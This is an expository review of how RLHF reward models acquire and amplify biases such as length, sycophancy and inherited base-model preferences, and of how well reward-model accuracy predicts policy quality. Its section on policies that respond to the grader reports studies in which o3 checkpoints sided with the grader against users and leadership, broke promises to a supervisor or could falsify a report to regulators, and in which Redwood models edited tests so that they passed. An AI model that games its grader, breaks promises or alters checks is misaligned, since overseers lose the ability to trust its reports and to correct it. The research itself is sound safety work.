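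These reward models would have the same accuracy on any test with comparisons of this kind. They differ only when the traits don't change together. Padding an answer with one unit of length without improving its explanation leaves its score unchanged under the first set of weights, raises it by 1 under the second and lowers it by 1 under the third. A few dozen comparisons between padded and plain answers would help to choose between the models, but more comparisons of the old kind would not.

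If a reward model doesn't separate two traits, this matters in training because the policy can produce one without the other. The traits are only partly correlated in real data, so raters' choices narrow down the weight on each. But an answer has far more traits than anyone can vary separately, so something other than the raters' reasons must determine the remaining weights.

### What the base model brings

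Experiments show that the pretrained model a reward model starts from is one such influence. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) followed up the contrast between "love" and "freedom" with a psychological word list that distinguishes agency, which covers individual goals ("success", "ability"), from communion, which covers relationships ("family", "friendship"). Across 27 prompts asking for the greatest thing and 27 asking for the worst, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words relatively higher as good things, while Gemma-based ones ranked communion words relatively higher. The ten highest-scoring tokens included, on average, five communion words and no agency words for Gemma, compared with 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for Llama.

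Public reward models differ in many respects besides their base model, so the researchers trained their own from a small Llama model and a small Gemma model, using identical comparisons and settings. The gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed during roughly the first third of training on 77,000 comparisons, and then stayed the same. Neither ranking is an error, because there is no correct answer to whether love is greater than freedom. Both models learned from the same choices, so the difference between them can't have come from the raters. That difference is also direct evidence that one set of choices is compatible with more than one reward.

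More data reduced the differences between reward models in some cases. About 100,000 comparisons from another dataset brought the Llama and Gemma models close together, but did not close the gap between either of them and a model that started from Qwen. Two public reward models, which other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, still differed strikingly. Their training method was designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, and it may also have preserved the base model's biases.

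Christian and colleagues found the split before any preference training, in the probabilities that the pretrained models assign to the words. They also applied the rearranged equation behind DPO to pairs of language models, which yields the reward that would have turned one model into the other. They weighted this reward by the words' probabilities to keep strings that neither model would produce from dominating the result. The reward that would turn Gemma into Llama scored "Freedom" highest of more than 85,000 tokens and "Love" second lowest. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models that they tried, from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters.

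These tests used one-word answers, and the scores of longer answers depend on many other things. Reward models may also inherit a preference for common words from pretraining. Christian and colleagues (2025) found that common English words tended to score higher than rare ones. After they controlled for common words often being positive, the effect remained in two of the ten reward models when the prompt asked for the best thing, and in eight when it asked for the worst. A language model learns how common each word is during pretraining, and the researchers suggest that this knowledge affects the reward, but they did not test this.

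Social prejudice can persist through preference training too, at least in policies. Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, gave language models the same message in African American English and in Standard American English. They then measured how probable the model found various traits as a description of the speaker. For a trait t, the association score is the average over message pairs of

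log [P(t | message in African American English) / P(t | message in Standard American English)].

A positive score means the model associates the trait with speakers of African American English. The researchers call such associations covert because the prompt never mentions race.

Barnhart and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B linked both very favourable and very unfavourable traits with African American English, and neutral ones with Standard American English. Three methods of preference training on data about helpfulness and harmlessness left this pattern largely in place. Training on about 75,000 of the examples translated into African American English moved the scores somewhat, but the pattern largely remained. Associations measured by naming a racial group changed more easily. One plausible reason is that hardly any comparison in such data depends on how a speaker's dialect is judged,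 so training does little to correct those judgements. Barnhart and colleagues similarly say that preference datasets often lack enough contrast to signal the desired behaviour. They also trained only a small set of added weights, and full training might change more. Reward models start from the same pretrained models as policies do, so they may well keep covert prejudices in the same way, but this experiment did not test them.

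### What the preference data bring

The best-documented pattern in preference data is that longer answers are chosen more often. In *A Long Way To Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) counted how often the longer answer was chosen in three datasets. It was chosen 55.7% of the time when people compared answers to general questions, 59.6% when votes on Stack Exchange decided, and 63.1% in artificial conversations where a language model had written one helpful and one unhelpful reply. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model based only on which answer was longer would give the longer answer a bonus of 0.23, 0.39 and 0.54 points, respectively.

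The imbalance is sometimes smaller. In the comparisons that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examines, chosen answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of less than 2%. People may also have good reason to prefer a longer answer that tells them more, so not all of the imbalance is bias.

Singhal and colleagues thought the imbalance was too small to explain how strongly reward correlated with length in the finished reward models, so they recorded the gap in score between the chosen and rejected answers in each training pair over several passes through the data. The gap stayed near zero for most pairs, so the model was learning little from them. It learned mainly from a minority of easy pairs, and in nearly all of those the longer answer had won. In most of the pairs it got confidently wrong, the shorter answer had won. A reward model can thus favor length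 much more than its raters did, because length is easy to detect and predicts which answer they chose in the easy pairs.

This evidence comes from observing training, and the easy pairs may have had other things in common. In the newer models that Fein and colleagues tested, the bias changed direction after developers curated the data against length, which is some further evidence that the data had been a cause. But the developers changed other things at the same time, so this was not a controlled experiment.

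Agreement with the user was also among the best predictors of which answer people preferred, according to a 2024 analysis by Sharma and colleagues that measured whether answers matched the user's beliefs. Lamparth and colleagues cite this analysis and conclude that several unwanted traits typically correlate with quality in preference data. The next section covers how raters' liking for agreement turns into a gap in the reward.

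Other comparisons in the data are hard to learn from because it is unclear which answer should have won. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) studied a DeBERTa-based reward model trained on 160,800 of Anthropic's comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. The model contradicted the human choice in 26% of these pairs even after training on them, compared with 43% for an earlier version from before training on this data. Training improved agreement overall, but it also reversed rankings that had matched the human choice in 8% of the pairs.

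To find out why, Revel and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo label each answer as helpful or not and harmless or not, and derived a preference from the labels. These preferences matched those of the human raters on 86% of the pairs that the reward model had ranked correctly both before and after training, but on only 34% of those it had ranked wrongly both times. The researchers infer that many of the disputed pairs are ambiguous or noisy. That is plausible, but the two language models could also disagree with people because they share leanings from pretraining. Having new people rate the same pairs could help distinguish between these explanations.

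Ambiguity alone doesn't favour any trait. If raters choose at random in some pairs, the fitted score gaps shrink for good and bad traits alike. Ambiguity leads to bias only when something tilts raters' choices in one direction. When neither answer is plainly more helpful, raters may prefer the more fluent or cheerful one, and the reward model then learns from that choice. Revel and colleagues found that their reward model scored eloquent text 0.81 points higher than other text with the same labels, and that it disagreed with the raters more often when entries were rewritten in a more positive tone. They didn't show that the unclear entries caused either effect.

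### What the raters bring

The conditions under which people rate answers could create such a bias, but so far this has been argued and not shown. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper about the French government's website for comparing chatbots, lists several possible sources of bias in users' votes as cautions for anyone who uses the data. People may favour a model that answers faster, or vote without reading both answers and go by length, tone or formatting. Confident wording and emojis may win votes even when the information is no better. The paper does not measure how large these effects are.

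Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, develop a more specific hypothesis. They propose that stressful or distressing work changes what raters prefer, for example by making warm and immediately reassuring answers more attractive. Let s stand for the rater's state at the time, and let r(A | s) be the value that a rater in that state places on answer A. The share of choices that the reward model has to match is then an average over all the states in which raters worked:

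P(A beats B) = E_s[σ(r(A | s) − r(B | s))].

If raters' states vary at random around a normal one, the effects mostly cancel out as the data grow, but the effects of a persistent shift do not. Suppose that rested raters choose the warmer of two equally useful answers half the time and exhausted raters choose it 70% of the time. If half of the labels come from exhausted raters, the warmer answer wins 60% of the comparisons, and the best-fitting reward model gives warmth a bonus of 0.41 points. Collecting more labels in the same way would make the estimate of this bonus more precise but would not remove it.

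Shared conditions also make raters less independent. A standard statistical formula gives the effective number of independent judgements as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judgements and ρ is the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.1, a hundred raters provide only about as much information as nine independent ones. The usual quality check, flagging raters who disagree with their colleagues, would not detect the problem, because a pressure that acts on everyone tends to make them agree.

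The mathematics shows only that averaging would not remove a shared shift in raters' preferences, if there is one. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present no data on whether preferences shift, and they acknowledge that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from people who screen harmful content, not people who rank chatbot answers. The two groups may overlap, because the same contractors can assign workers to both tasks. To test the hypothesis, researchers would need to compare the same raters' choices under different conditions. Public preference datasets often include the time of each choice, but seldom the rater's workload, breaks or previous tasks.

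## How does training turn a slight bias into a common habit?

The half-point bonus for bullet points in the earlier example reflects a mild preference, since raters picked the other answer 38% of the time. But a policy trained against a reward model with this bonus can end up using bullet points in most of its answers, because training maximizes the average score rather than matching the raters' proportions.

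### The amplification formula

The ideal policy under a KL penalty gives each answer a weight of π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β). Suppose that answers with a certain trait have the same spread of scores as other answers, only shifted up by a fixed advantage a. Their weight then grows by an extra factor of exp(a / β). If the trait appears in a share p₀ of the starting model's answers and a share p of the trained policy's answers, then

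p / (1 − p) = exp(a / β) · p₀ / (1 − p₀).

Training multiplies the odds of the trait by exp(a / β). The table shows the result for an advantage of half a point.

| β | Odds multiplied by | Share after training, from 1% | Share after training, from 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.65 | 1.6% | 0.02% |
| 0.5 | 2.72 | 2.7% | 0.03% |
| 0.2 | 12.2 | 11.0% | 0.12% |
| 0.1 | 148 | 60.0% | 1.5% |
| 0.05 | 22,026 | 99.6% | 68.8% |

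The reward model is the same in every row. At β = 0.5, the trait goes from 1% of answers to 2.7%, which few users would notice. At β = 0.1, it appears in most answers. The raters' odds were 62 to 38, or about 1.65. Training multiplies the policy's odds by this number at β = 1 and by its tenth power at β = 0.1.

The formula describes the end point of ideal training, and developers usually stop earlier. Training also can't reinforce a trait until the trait appears in a sampled answer. In a run that samples 4,096 answers per step, a trait found in one answer in a million turns up about once in 244 steps. Finally, the formula treats every prompt separately, but a real policy uses the same weights for all of them. A habit can therefore spread to prompts where the reward doesn't favour it, as OpenAI's evidence on creature words suggests.

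Best-of-N also amplifies a trait, but only up to a limit set by N. If the trait appears in 1% of answers and those answers always score highest, the user sees it whenever at least one of the N samples has it. For N = 16, the probability is 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15%. Reaching 60% would take at least 92 samples per prompt. These figures assume the worst case, since answers with a half-point advantage will often lose to answers that are better in other ways.

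### When agreement with the user grows

Real traits rarely have a fixed advantage. Agreement with a mistaken user may score well in a warm, fluent answer and badly in a clumsy one. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived a condition that doesn't need this assumption. Their β is the inverse of the KL coefficient. In terms of the KL coefficient, their main result is

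E_π\*[g] − E_π₀[g] = Cov_π₀(g, exp(r / β)) / Z(x).

Here g is any number that describes an answer's behaviour, such as 1 if the answer endorses the user's mistake and 0 if it corrects it. The left side is how much training changes the average of g. The covariance on the right is positive when, among the starting model's own answers, those with a higher g tend to have a higher exp(r / β). Since Z(x) is positive, a behaviour becomes more common exactly when this covariance is positive.

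For a behaviour that is either present or absent, the result becomes

p − p₀ = p₀(1 − p₀)(m₁ − m₀) / Z(x),

where m₁ is the average of exp(r / β) over answers that agree with the user and m₀ is the average over answers that correct the user. A fixed advantage is the special case in which m₁ is exp(a / β) times m₀.

When β is large, training changes the model only slightly and exp(r / β) is close to 1 + r / β. Then only the average scores matter, and agreement grows if agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones. Shapira and colleagues call the difference between these averages the mean reward gap.

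With a smaller β, a few answers with very high scores can outweigh the averages. In one of their examples, every agreeing answer scores 1, and correcting answers score 0, except for one in a hundred that scores 3. Agreeing answers therefore average 1, while correcting answers average 0.03. If the starting model agrees half the time, training with β = 1 raises agreement to 70%. With β = 0.25, agreement falls to 3%, because exp(3 / 0.25) is so large that the rare high-scoring corrections outweigh all the other answers.

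Training can also reverse a preference for correction. If the two groups swap places, a reward model that scores correction clearly higher on average trains a policy that agrees with the user 97% of the time. An audit could easily miss this, because a sample of 64 agreeing answers has about a 53% chance of containing none of the one-in-a-hundred kind.

The factor p₀(1 − p₀) explains why a confident starting model is harder to shift. It is 0.25 when the model agrees half the time, but only 0.0001 when it agrees once in 10,000 answers. Shapira and colleagues conclude that confidence effectively eliminates the amplification. This holds for light and moderate training, but in the last column of the table, where β = 0.05, a trait that started in one answer in 10,000 ends up in more than two-thirds of answers.

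Best-of-N follows a similar rule. If U(y) is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than y, the average of g changes by N · Cov(g, U^(N−1)), with the covariance again taken over the starting model's answers. Only the order of the scores matters, so an answer that outscores the rest by a tenth of a point gets the same benefit as one that outscores them by ten points.

### From raters' choices to the reward gap

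Training amplifies a gap in the reward but does not create it. In RLHF the gap comes from the comparisons, and specifically from those between an answer that agrees with the user and one that corrects the user. Let P be the probability that raters choose the agreeing answer in such a pair. Shapira and colleagues measure rater bias as the average log-odds over these pairs:

B(x) = E[log(P / (1 − P))].

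If the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters correctly and the data are unlimited, B(x) equals the mean reward gap. Raters who choose the agreeing answer 62% of the time in every such pair therefore give agreement an advantage of half a point, the value used in the table.

Agreement can win most comparisons without becoming more common. Suppose that 90% of agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, but the other 10%, perhaps because they are dangerous, win only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of all comparisons, but B(x) is −0.09, and light training makes agreement rarer. When the Bradley–Terry model doesn't fit the raters' choices, B(x) and the reward gap can have opposite signs, unless B(x) is large compared with the error of the fit.

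This bias favors whatever view the user expresses. It can favor agreement both on prompts that support a policy and on prompts that oppose it, so a dataset with equal numbers of each would not remove it. Shapira and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Raters may choose the answer that feels more supportive even when they don't share the user's belief, or they may share the user's mistaken belief and choose the answer that agrees with it. If the second reason matters, the bias should be stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. The researchers present this as a conjecture and did not test it.

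One study tested how often public reward models favour answers that agree with a user's mistake over answers that correct it. It used factual questions with a user's mistake added, either as a hesitant suggestion of a wrong answer or as a challenge to the model's first reply ("Are you sure?"). For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers under instructions to agree and 64 under instructions to correct the user. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The share was similar across benchmarks and reward models with different architectures, and slightly higher when the user challenged the model.

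The researchers then split the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N to answers from a different model. As N grew, agreement became more common on prompts with a positive gap and less common on the others. This supports the theory, but the test was fairly easy because the scores used to predict the direction came from the same kind of reward model that selected the answers. The test mainly shows that the gap carried over from one model's answers to another's.

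A version of the policy trained with PPO also agreed with users' mistakes more often than its SFT version did over the full set of prompts. This result is harder to interpret because most of the prompts had a gap in favour of correction. The overall increase must have come from larger effects on the remaining prompts, from a few answers with extreme scores, or from some other part of that model's training. Shapira and colleagues also used their theory to derive a penalty on agreement that would exactly cancel the growth, but they did not train a policy with it.

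### Traits that accompany quality

The covariance in the formula doesn't depend on why a trait and a high score occur together, so a trait can become more common even if it has no effect on the reward model's score.

Suppose a reward model scores good explanations 1 and poor ones 0, based only on their quality. Half of the starting model's answers are good, and it uses an analogy in 40% of its good answers and 10% of its poor ones, or 25% overall. Training with β = 0.5 raises the share of good answers to 88%, which in turn raises the share with analogies to 36%, even though removing an analogy from an answer would not change its score.

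However strong the training, this kind of growth can't raise the share of answers with analogies above 40% in this example, because only 40% of the good answers contain them. A trait with its own bonus has no such limit and can approach 100%. But if nearly all of a model's best answers share a trait, its limit is also close to 100% even without a bonus, and the final policy looks the same in both cases.

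In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) found experimentally that a trait associated with better answers became more common even under reward models that did not favour it. The trait stopped spreading once it was no longer associated with quality.

This makes it hard to diagnose a habit from the trained policy. A developer who finds too many analogies can't conclude that the reward model gives analogies higher scores. If it doesn't, correcting its scores for them would add a new bias against a harmless device. As with the goblins, the better test is to compare the reward model's scores for the same answer with and without the trait.

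### What later work changed about overoptimisation

A policy picks up many traits at once, and some of them improve its answers. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats overoptimisation as the combined effect of many smaller exploits of the reward model. For several years, the standard description of overoptimisation was the rise-and-fall curve that Gao, Schulman and Hilton fitted in their 2022 simulation. The curve matched their experiments well, but it gave no clear rule for how the peak depends on the amount of preference data, and it was based only on scalar reward models.

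*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* supplies a rule for the data. In its theoretical model, the true rewards of different answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, no method can gain more than

s · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2qM)}),

where q is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. While K is the smaller of the two terms, moving further from the starting model can still pay off. Once K is larger than the logarithm, further movement can't raise the limit and risks exploiting errors in the reward model. The paper therefore recommends letting K grow in line with log(qM).

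The researchers trained reward models on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000, labelled by a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters. They then used best-of-N with up to 8,192 answers per prompt. For the smallest reward model, the best gold score was almost perfectly linear in √(log M) (R² = 0.992), while a line in M itself fitted badly (R² = 0.571). The number of comparisons grew 500-fold, but √(log M) grew by only about 40%. A line in log M fitted nearly as well (R² = 0.990), so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth.

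The same pattern appeared when random noise reversed about a third of the labels. But the experiments did not include a bias that raters share, which is harder to overcome than random noise. They also selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model instead of training a policy.

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies for creative writing, using LLM judges as the reward. They first fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, with users' votes as the labels. This model agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs and served as the gold evaluator. They then trained smaller judges on its verdicts. Some gave only a verdict and learned by imitation, and others reasoned before answering and learned through GRPO. To train a policy, they repeatedly had it write two stories for a prompt, had a judge pick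 one, and used DPO to update the policy on that choice.

The judges that reasoned were more accurate at every size on a fixed set of stories. Yet in seven of eight matched settings, the gold evaluator gave higher ratings to the policy trained with a verdict-only judge. The verdict-only judges' policies peaked 126 Elo points higher on average, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about two comparisons in three. After the peak, they lost 60 points on average, compared with 130 for the reasoning judges' policies. In a separate experiment, training with a reasoning judge that was 79.2% accurate produced a stronger policy than training with a later version of the same judge that was 82.3% accurate.

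These results weaken the assumption that a reward model that is more accurate on the audit distribution is safer to train against. But the experiment doesn't show that reasoning itself does harm, because the two kinds of judge also differed in training method. The gold evaluator may also have favoured stories from the verdict-only side, since it too gave only verdicts. When another, larger model compared 80 pairs of stories, it chose the one from the verdict-only side 42 times, barely more than half.

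Raychev and colleagues also varied β between 0.1 and 0.002 with a verdict-only judge. The smallest value gave the highest peak gold rating, 1,122 compared with 357 for the largest. A weaker penalty helped, although the amplification formula implies that it also strengthens every bias. The runs were short and a smoothed estimate of the KL divergence stayed below 1, so the policies may still have been on the rising part of the curve. With a good judge, the early gains in quality can also outweigh the damage from its biases.

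A policy could still have strong habits despite a high gold rating. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best-rated version of a policy began with the same line. A judge that compares two stories at a time can favor a good opening each time it appears, but it cannot detect that almost every story has it.

### Policies that respond to the grader

In all of these cases, the reward strengthens habits that the policy already has. A capable model may also learn a more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and providing it. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that its o3 model had increasingly reasoned about how tasks were graded or supervised during parts of its reinforcement learning. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, then measured whether a model's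 beliefs about the grader change its behaviour. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeking model and a well-behaved one act alike. The researchers therefore created a conflict. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented articles, memos and papers. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded a certain coding style and another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. If G is the grader, D the other authority, f a style and ¬f its opposite, the measure is the difference in how often the two copies use f:

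gap = rate of f (G wants f, D wants ¬f) − rate of f (G wants ¬f, D wants f).

A positive gap means that the model favors the grader's preference over users'. Describing only the grader's preference would not have been enough, because a model might infer that users share it and adopt the style for them. The documents described preferences but never showed a model acting on them, so the copies had no example to imitate.

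The researchers applied this method to four checkpoints (saved versions) of o3 from a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They tested three harmless choices of Python style, such as single or double quotation marks, on 14 coding task sets. From the early to the late checkpoint, the average gap in the grader's favour grew against every other authority. Gaps between the other authorities changed much less, so the late model had not simply become more responsive to documents of any kind. The increase was clear on two of the four main task sets, and results were mixed on the other two.

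They then replaced coding style with honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its task. These are the shares of runs in which it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

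The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late model already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so the documents did not make it dishonest. Its behaviour changed because it believed the grader rewarded honesty, even though the same documents described leadership as wanting the task finished. The pattern was similar in a second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators.

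The copies in this study changed their coding style without being rewarded for it, because they had learned what a grader was supposed to like. This is not covered by the amplification formula, which assumes that a trait grows from its share in the starting model as training rewards it. A reward-seeking policy might learn a reward model's preferences in the same way, from a description in its training data. The study did not test this with a learned reward model, since the grader in its documents was an automatic one for code.

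The evidence on o3 comes from a single training run and mostly from short tasks. Fine-tuning on the documents may also have changed the models in ways the researchers did not measure. Their strongest independent check used two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to pass by editing the tests. For the version based on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, the average gap in favour of the grader on one style choice was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For the version based on Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points, compared with 2. Redwood had separately reported that the gpt-oss model learned reward-seeking faster and reasoned about it more openly, which fits the larger increase.

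## How well do reward models match human raters?

People who compare the same two answers often disagree. In the 2022 InstructGPT project, two contractors judging the same pair preferred the same answer about 73% of the time. Newer projects report similar figures, even with experts. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and two experts agreed 71.4% of the time on average.

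Two people flipping coins would agree on half of the pairs, so researchers often convert agreement into kappa, a scale on which chance agreement is 0 and perfect agreement is 1. For these experts, agreement of 71.4% gives a kappa of (0.714 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.43. Kappa ranged from 0.50 for reports on law and regulation to 0.35 for reports on the arts.

### The highest accuracy a reward model can reach

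A reward model's accuracy has a ceiling because the model can't predict choices that depend on who happens to be rating. This ceiling can be higher than the rate at which raters agree with each other. A model that always picks the more popular answer can agree with a rater more often than a second rater does, because the second rater sometimes picks the less popular one. The paper on research reports still treats rater agreement, at 71.4%, as a practical upper bound.

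Let p be the share of raters who pick the more popular answer in a pair. Two raters agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², while the best possible model agrees with a rater with probability p. If p is the same for every pair, 73% agreement means that p is 84%. But raters would also agree 73% of the time if they were unanimous on 46% of the pairs and evenly split on the rest, and then the best possible model would reach only 73%. In general, if raters agree at rate A, the ceiling lies between A and

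[1 + √(2A − 1)] / 2.

The InstructGPT figure therefore doesn't show whether a reward model that scores 73% has reached the highest achievable accuracy or is 11 points below it. Having many people rate each pair would help settle this. *TripScore* (2025), a paper on judging travel plans, assumes that raters are equally reliable on every comparison and, with three possible verdicts, converts 71.7% agreement into an accuracy ceiling of about 84%.

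The ceiling is higher when the test label is a majority vote, because individual raters' mistakes partly cancel out. If each rater picks the more popular answer 84% of the time, a majority of three picks it 93% of the time. The paper on research reports describes its rubric model's 65.7% as most of the way to the ceiling. Against a single expert's choices, the ceiling could be as high as 83%, so the model may have much more room to improve.

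Accuracy figures from panels also need care, because a rater's own vote can count toward the majority they are scored against. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of designers' preferences between graphic designs, reports 74.1% accuracy for a typical member of a five-person panel. This is the average share of the panel that voted with the majority, including each person's own vote, so five people flipping coins would score 69%.

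### Current figures

Researchers measure a reward model's accuracy by counting how often it gives the higher score to the answer that people chose, in comparisons not used in its training. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) did this in *Skywork-Reward-V2* with an internal set of human judgements. Three of their reward models agreed with people on 71.0%, 75.6% and 81.2% of the pairs, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o and 72.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best of the three has only 8 billion parameters, so a small specialised model can agree with raters more often than a much larger general one.

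The 81.2% and 73% figures come from different raters and different pairs, so they don't show that this model exceeds human agreement. The annotators who checked the Skywork training data could use search engines, run code and consult other language models. If the test set's raters worked the same way, they probably agreed with one another more often than people who only read two answers.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) provides a public test set of 16,038 votes by 6,120 visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous models. The best reward model in the original tests matched 66.6% of the votes, excluding ties. The leading Skywork model later matched 77.3%, and an experimental version trained on more data matched 79.8%. The highest possible match rate for these votes must therefore be at least about 80%, unless some of the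 votes leaked into the training data, which Frick and colleagues acknowledge is a real possibility.

An average score can hide a serious weakness. RM-Bench, another benchmark, varies the style of correct and incorrect answers. An older Skywork model with 27 billion parameters scored 88.9% on the easy pairs, in which style favours the correct answer. On the hard pairs, in which style favours the wrong answer, it scored 42.1%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. The newer 8-billion-parameter model scored 97.0% on the easy pairs and 86.5% on the hard ones.

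### Does accuracy predict a good policy?

Developers ultimately care about the policy trained with a reward model, so Frick and colleagues had people judge such policies. They chose nine popular reward models that did well on the original RewardBench and had each one score 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. They then used DPO to train a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B on each reward model's preferences. Visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes on these policies and three unmodified models, without knowing which was which. The nine policies received ratings between 1172 and 1216, compared with 1178 for the original Llama model. Four were rated slightly below the original, though within the margin of error.

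The nine reward models' scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with these ratings. All were near the top of the leaderboard, where small differences may reflect tuning to the benchmark more than real quality. Liu, Zeng and colleagues similarly found that, among 31 open reward models, as scores on the original RewardBench rose from about 80 to over 90, results on newer benchmarks sometimes improved, sometimes got worse and sometimes stayed the same.

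Accuracy on human votes predicted the ratings best, especially accuracy in a reward model's weakest categories. Those categories plausibly matter because a policy can exploit a weakness in any area. Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 for their benchmark. But they compared many measures against the same nine outcomes, so the best measure would probably predict less well on a new set of reward models.

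*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison. Its benchmark has 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. In most categories, a reward model must score one good answer above three bad ones, so guessing gives 25%. To test whether benchmark scores predict best-of-N performance, the researchers generated 16 answers to each question in seven standard tests with a model from the open Tulu family, then used each of 113 reward models to select one. The correlation between benchmark score and the quality of the selected answers was 0.87.

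Training the same Tulu model with PPO against 17 reward models gave very different results. Before this training, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The best-of-16 column covers a different set of tests, so scores can be meaningfully compared only within a column.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built on Tulu models, with matching training prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
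| Two built on Tulu, with other training prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built on Llama Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Three built on Tulu, trained on reversed preferences | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

Across all 17 reward models, the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is 0.72. It falls to −0.72 when the three models trained on deliberately reversed preferences are excluded. The benchmark can identify a very bad reward model, but among the other 14, those with higher scores tended to produce worse policies. The reward model with the highest score, 72.9, improved the policy by only 0.4 points, while one that scored 55.6 produced the best policy.

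The three bad models also raise the correlations between benchmarks. Across all 17 reward models, RewardBench 2 scores have a correlation of 0.97 with the original RewardBench, 0.96 with RM-Bench and 0.89 with accuracy on Frick and colleagues' human votes. Without the three bad models, the correlation with accuracy on human votes falls to about 0.5.

Malik and colleagues attribute the poor PPO results to a mismatch between reward model and policy. Llama Instruct and Tulu share a pretrained model but were fine-tuned differently. The gap remained when the researchers lowered β. Best-of-N may conceal such a mismatch because, unlike PPO, it doesn't move the policy towards new answers. The researchers reported the best version saved during each run, so a policy that improved and then collapsed could still look good.

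Three Llama-based reward models are too few to establish a general rule, and other evidence suggests the opposite. Liu, Zeng and colleagues trained a Qwen policy with four reward models. The Llama-based one raised the policy's average score on four chat benchmarks to 52.3, compared with 50.2 for the Qwen-based one. Reward models with higher average benchmark scores of their own also produced better policies, and the same was true when the starting policy was Llama. The Llama-based reward model was larger and more accurate than the Qwen-based one, which may have outweighed any harm from having a different base model than the policy. Chat benchmarks also measure different qualities from the tests that Malik and colleagues used, many of which have checkable answers.

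Further studies found at best a loose connection between a reward model's accuracy and how much it improves the policy. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that larger reward models, up to 72 billion parameters, trained better chat policies, but that a higher RewardBench score did not necessarily lead to a better policy. With its smallest reward model, the policy tended to raise its reward by writing longer answers. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) tested accuracy measures that account for how harmful each mistake is. These predicted the policy's improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings.

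### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Two reward models can choose the same answers because of different traits. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) showed how much this could matter, using two LLM judges that explain their verdicts: Qwen3-14B, a general model, and RRM-32B, a larger model trained for judging. The table gives their accuracy on three benchmarks and the share of their correct verdicts that came with an unsound explanation.

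| Benchmark | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Accuracy, RRM-32B | Unsound, Qwen3-14B | Unsound, RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| Chatbot Arena votes | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

The researchers trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy against each judge. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy's average score on tests of science, code, instruction following and general ability kept improving with Qwen3-14B as the judge and collapsed with RRM-32B.

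Their explanation is that the policy learned to exploit the judge's bad reasons for preferring an answer. In one of their examples, a user has frozen during a presentation. One answer is kind and has bullet points, while the other is cold. A judge that prefers the kind answer for its bullet points gets credit on a benchmark, but a policy trained against it will learn to write bullet points.

To measure this, Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro prepare a reference explanation for each pair and check whether the judge's explanation matched it. They defined a fidelity score as the share of all pairs for which the judge gave both the right verdict and a matching explanation. The score's correlation with the average performance of the trained policies was between 0.92 and 0.96, depending on the benchmark, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for accuracy alone.

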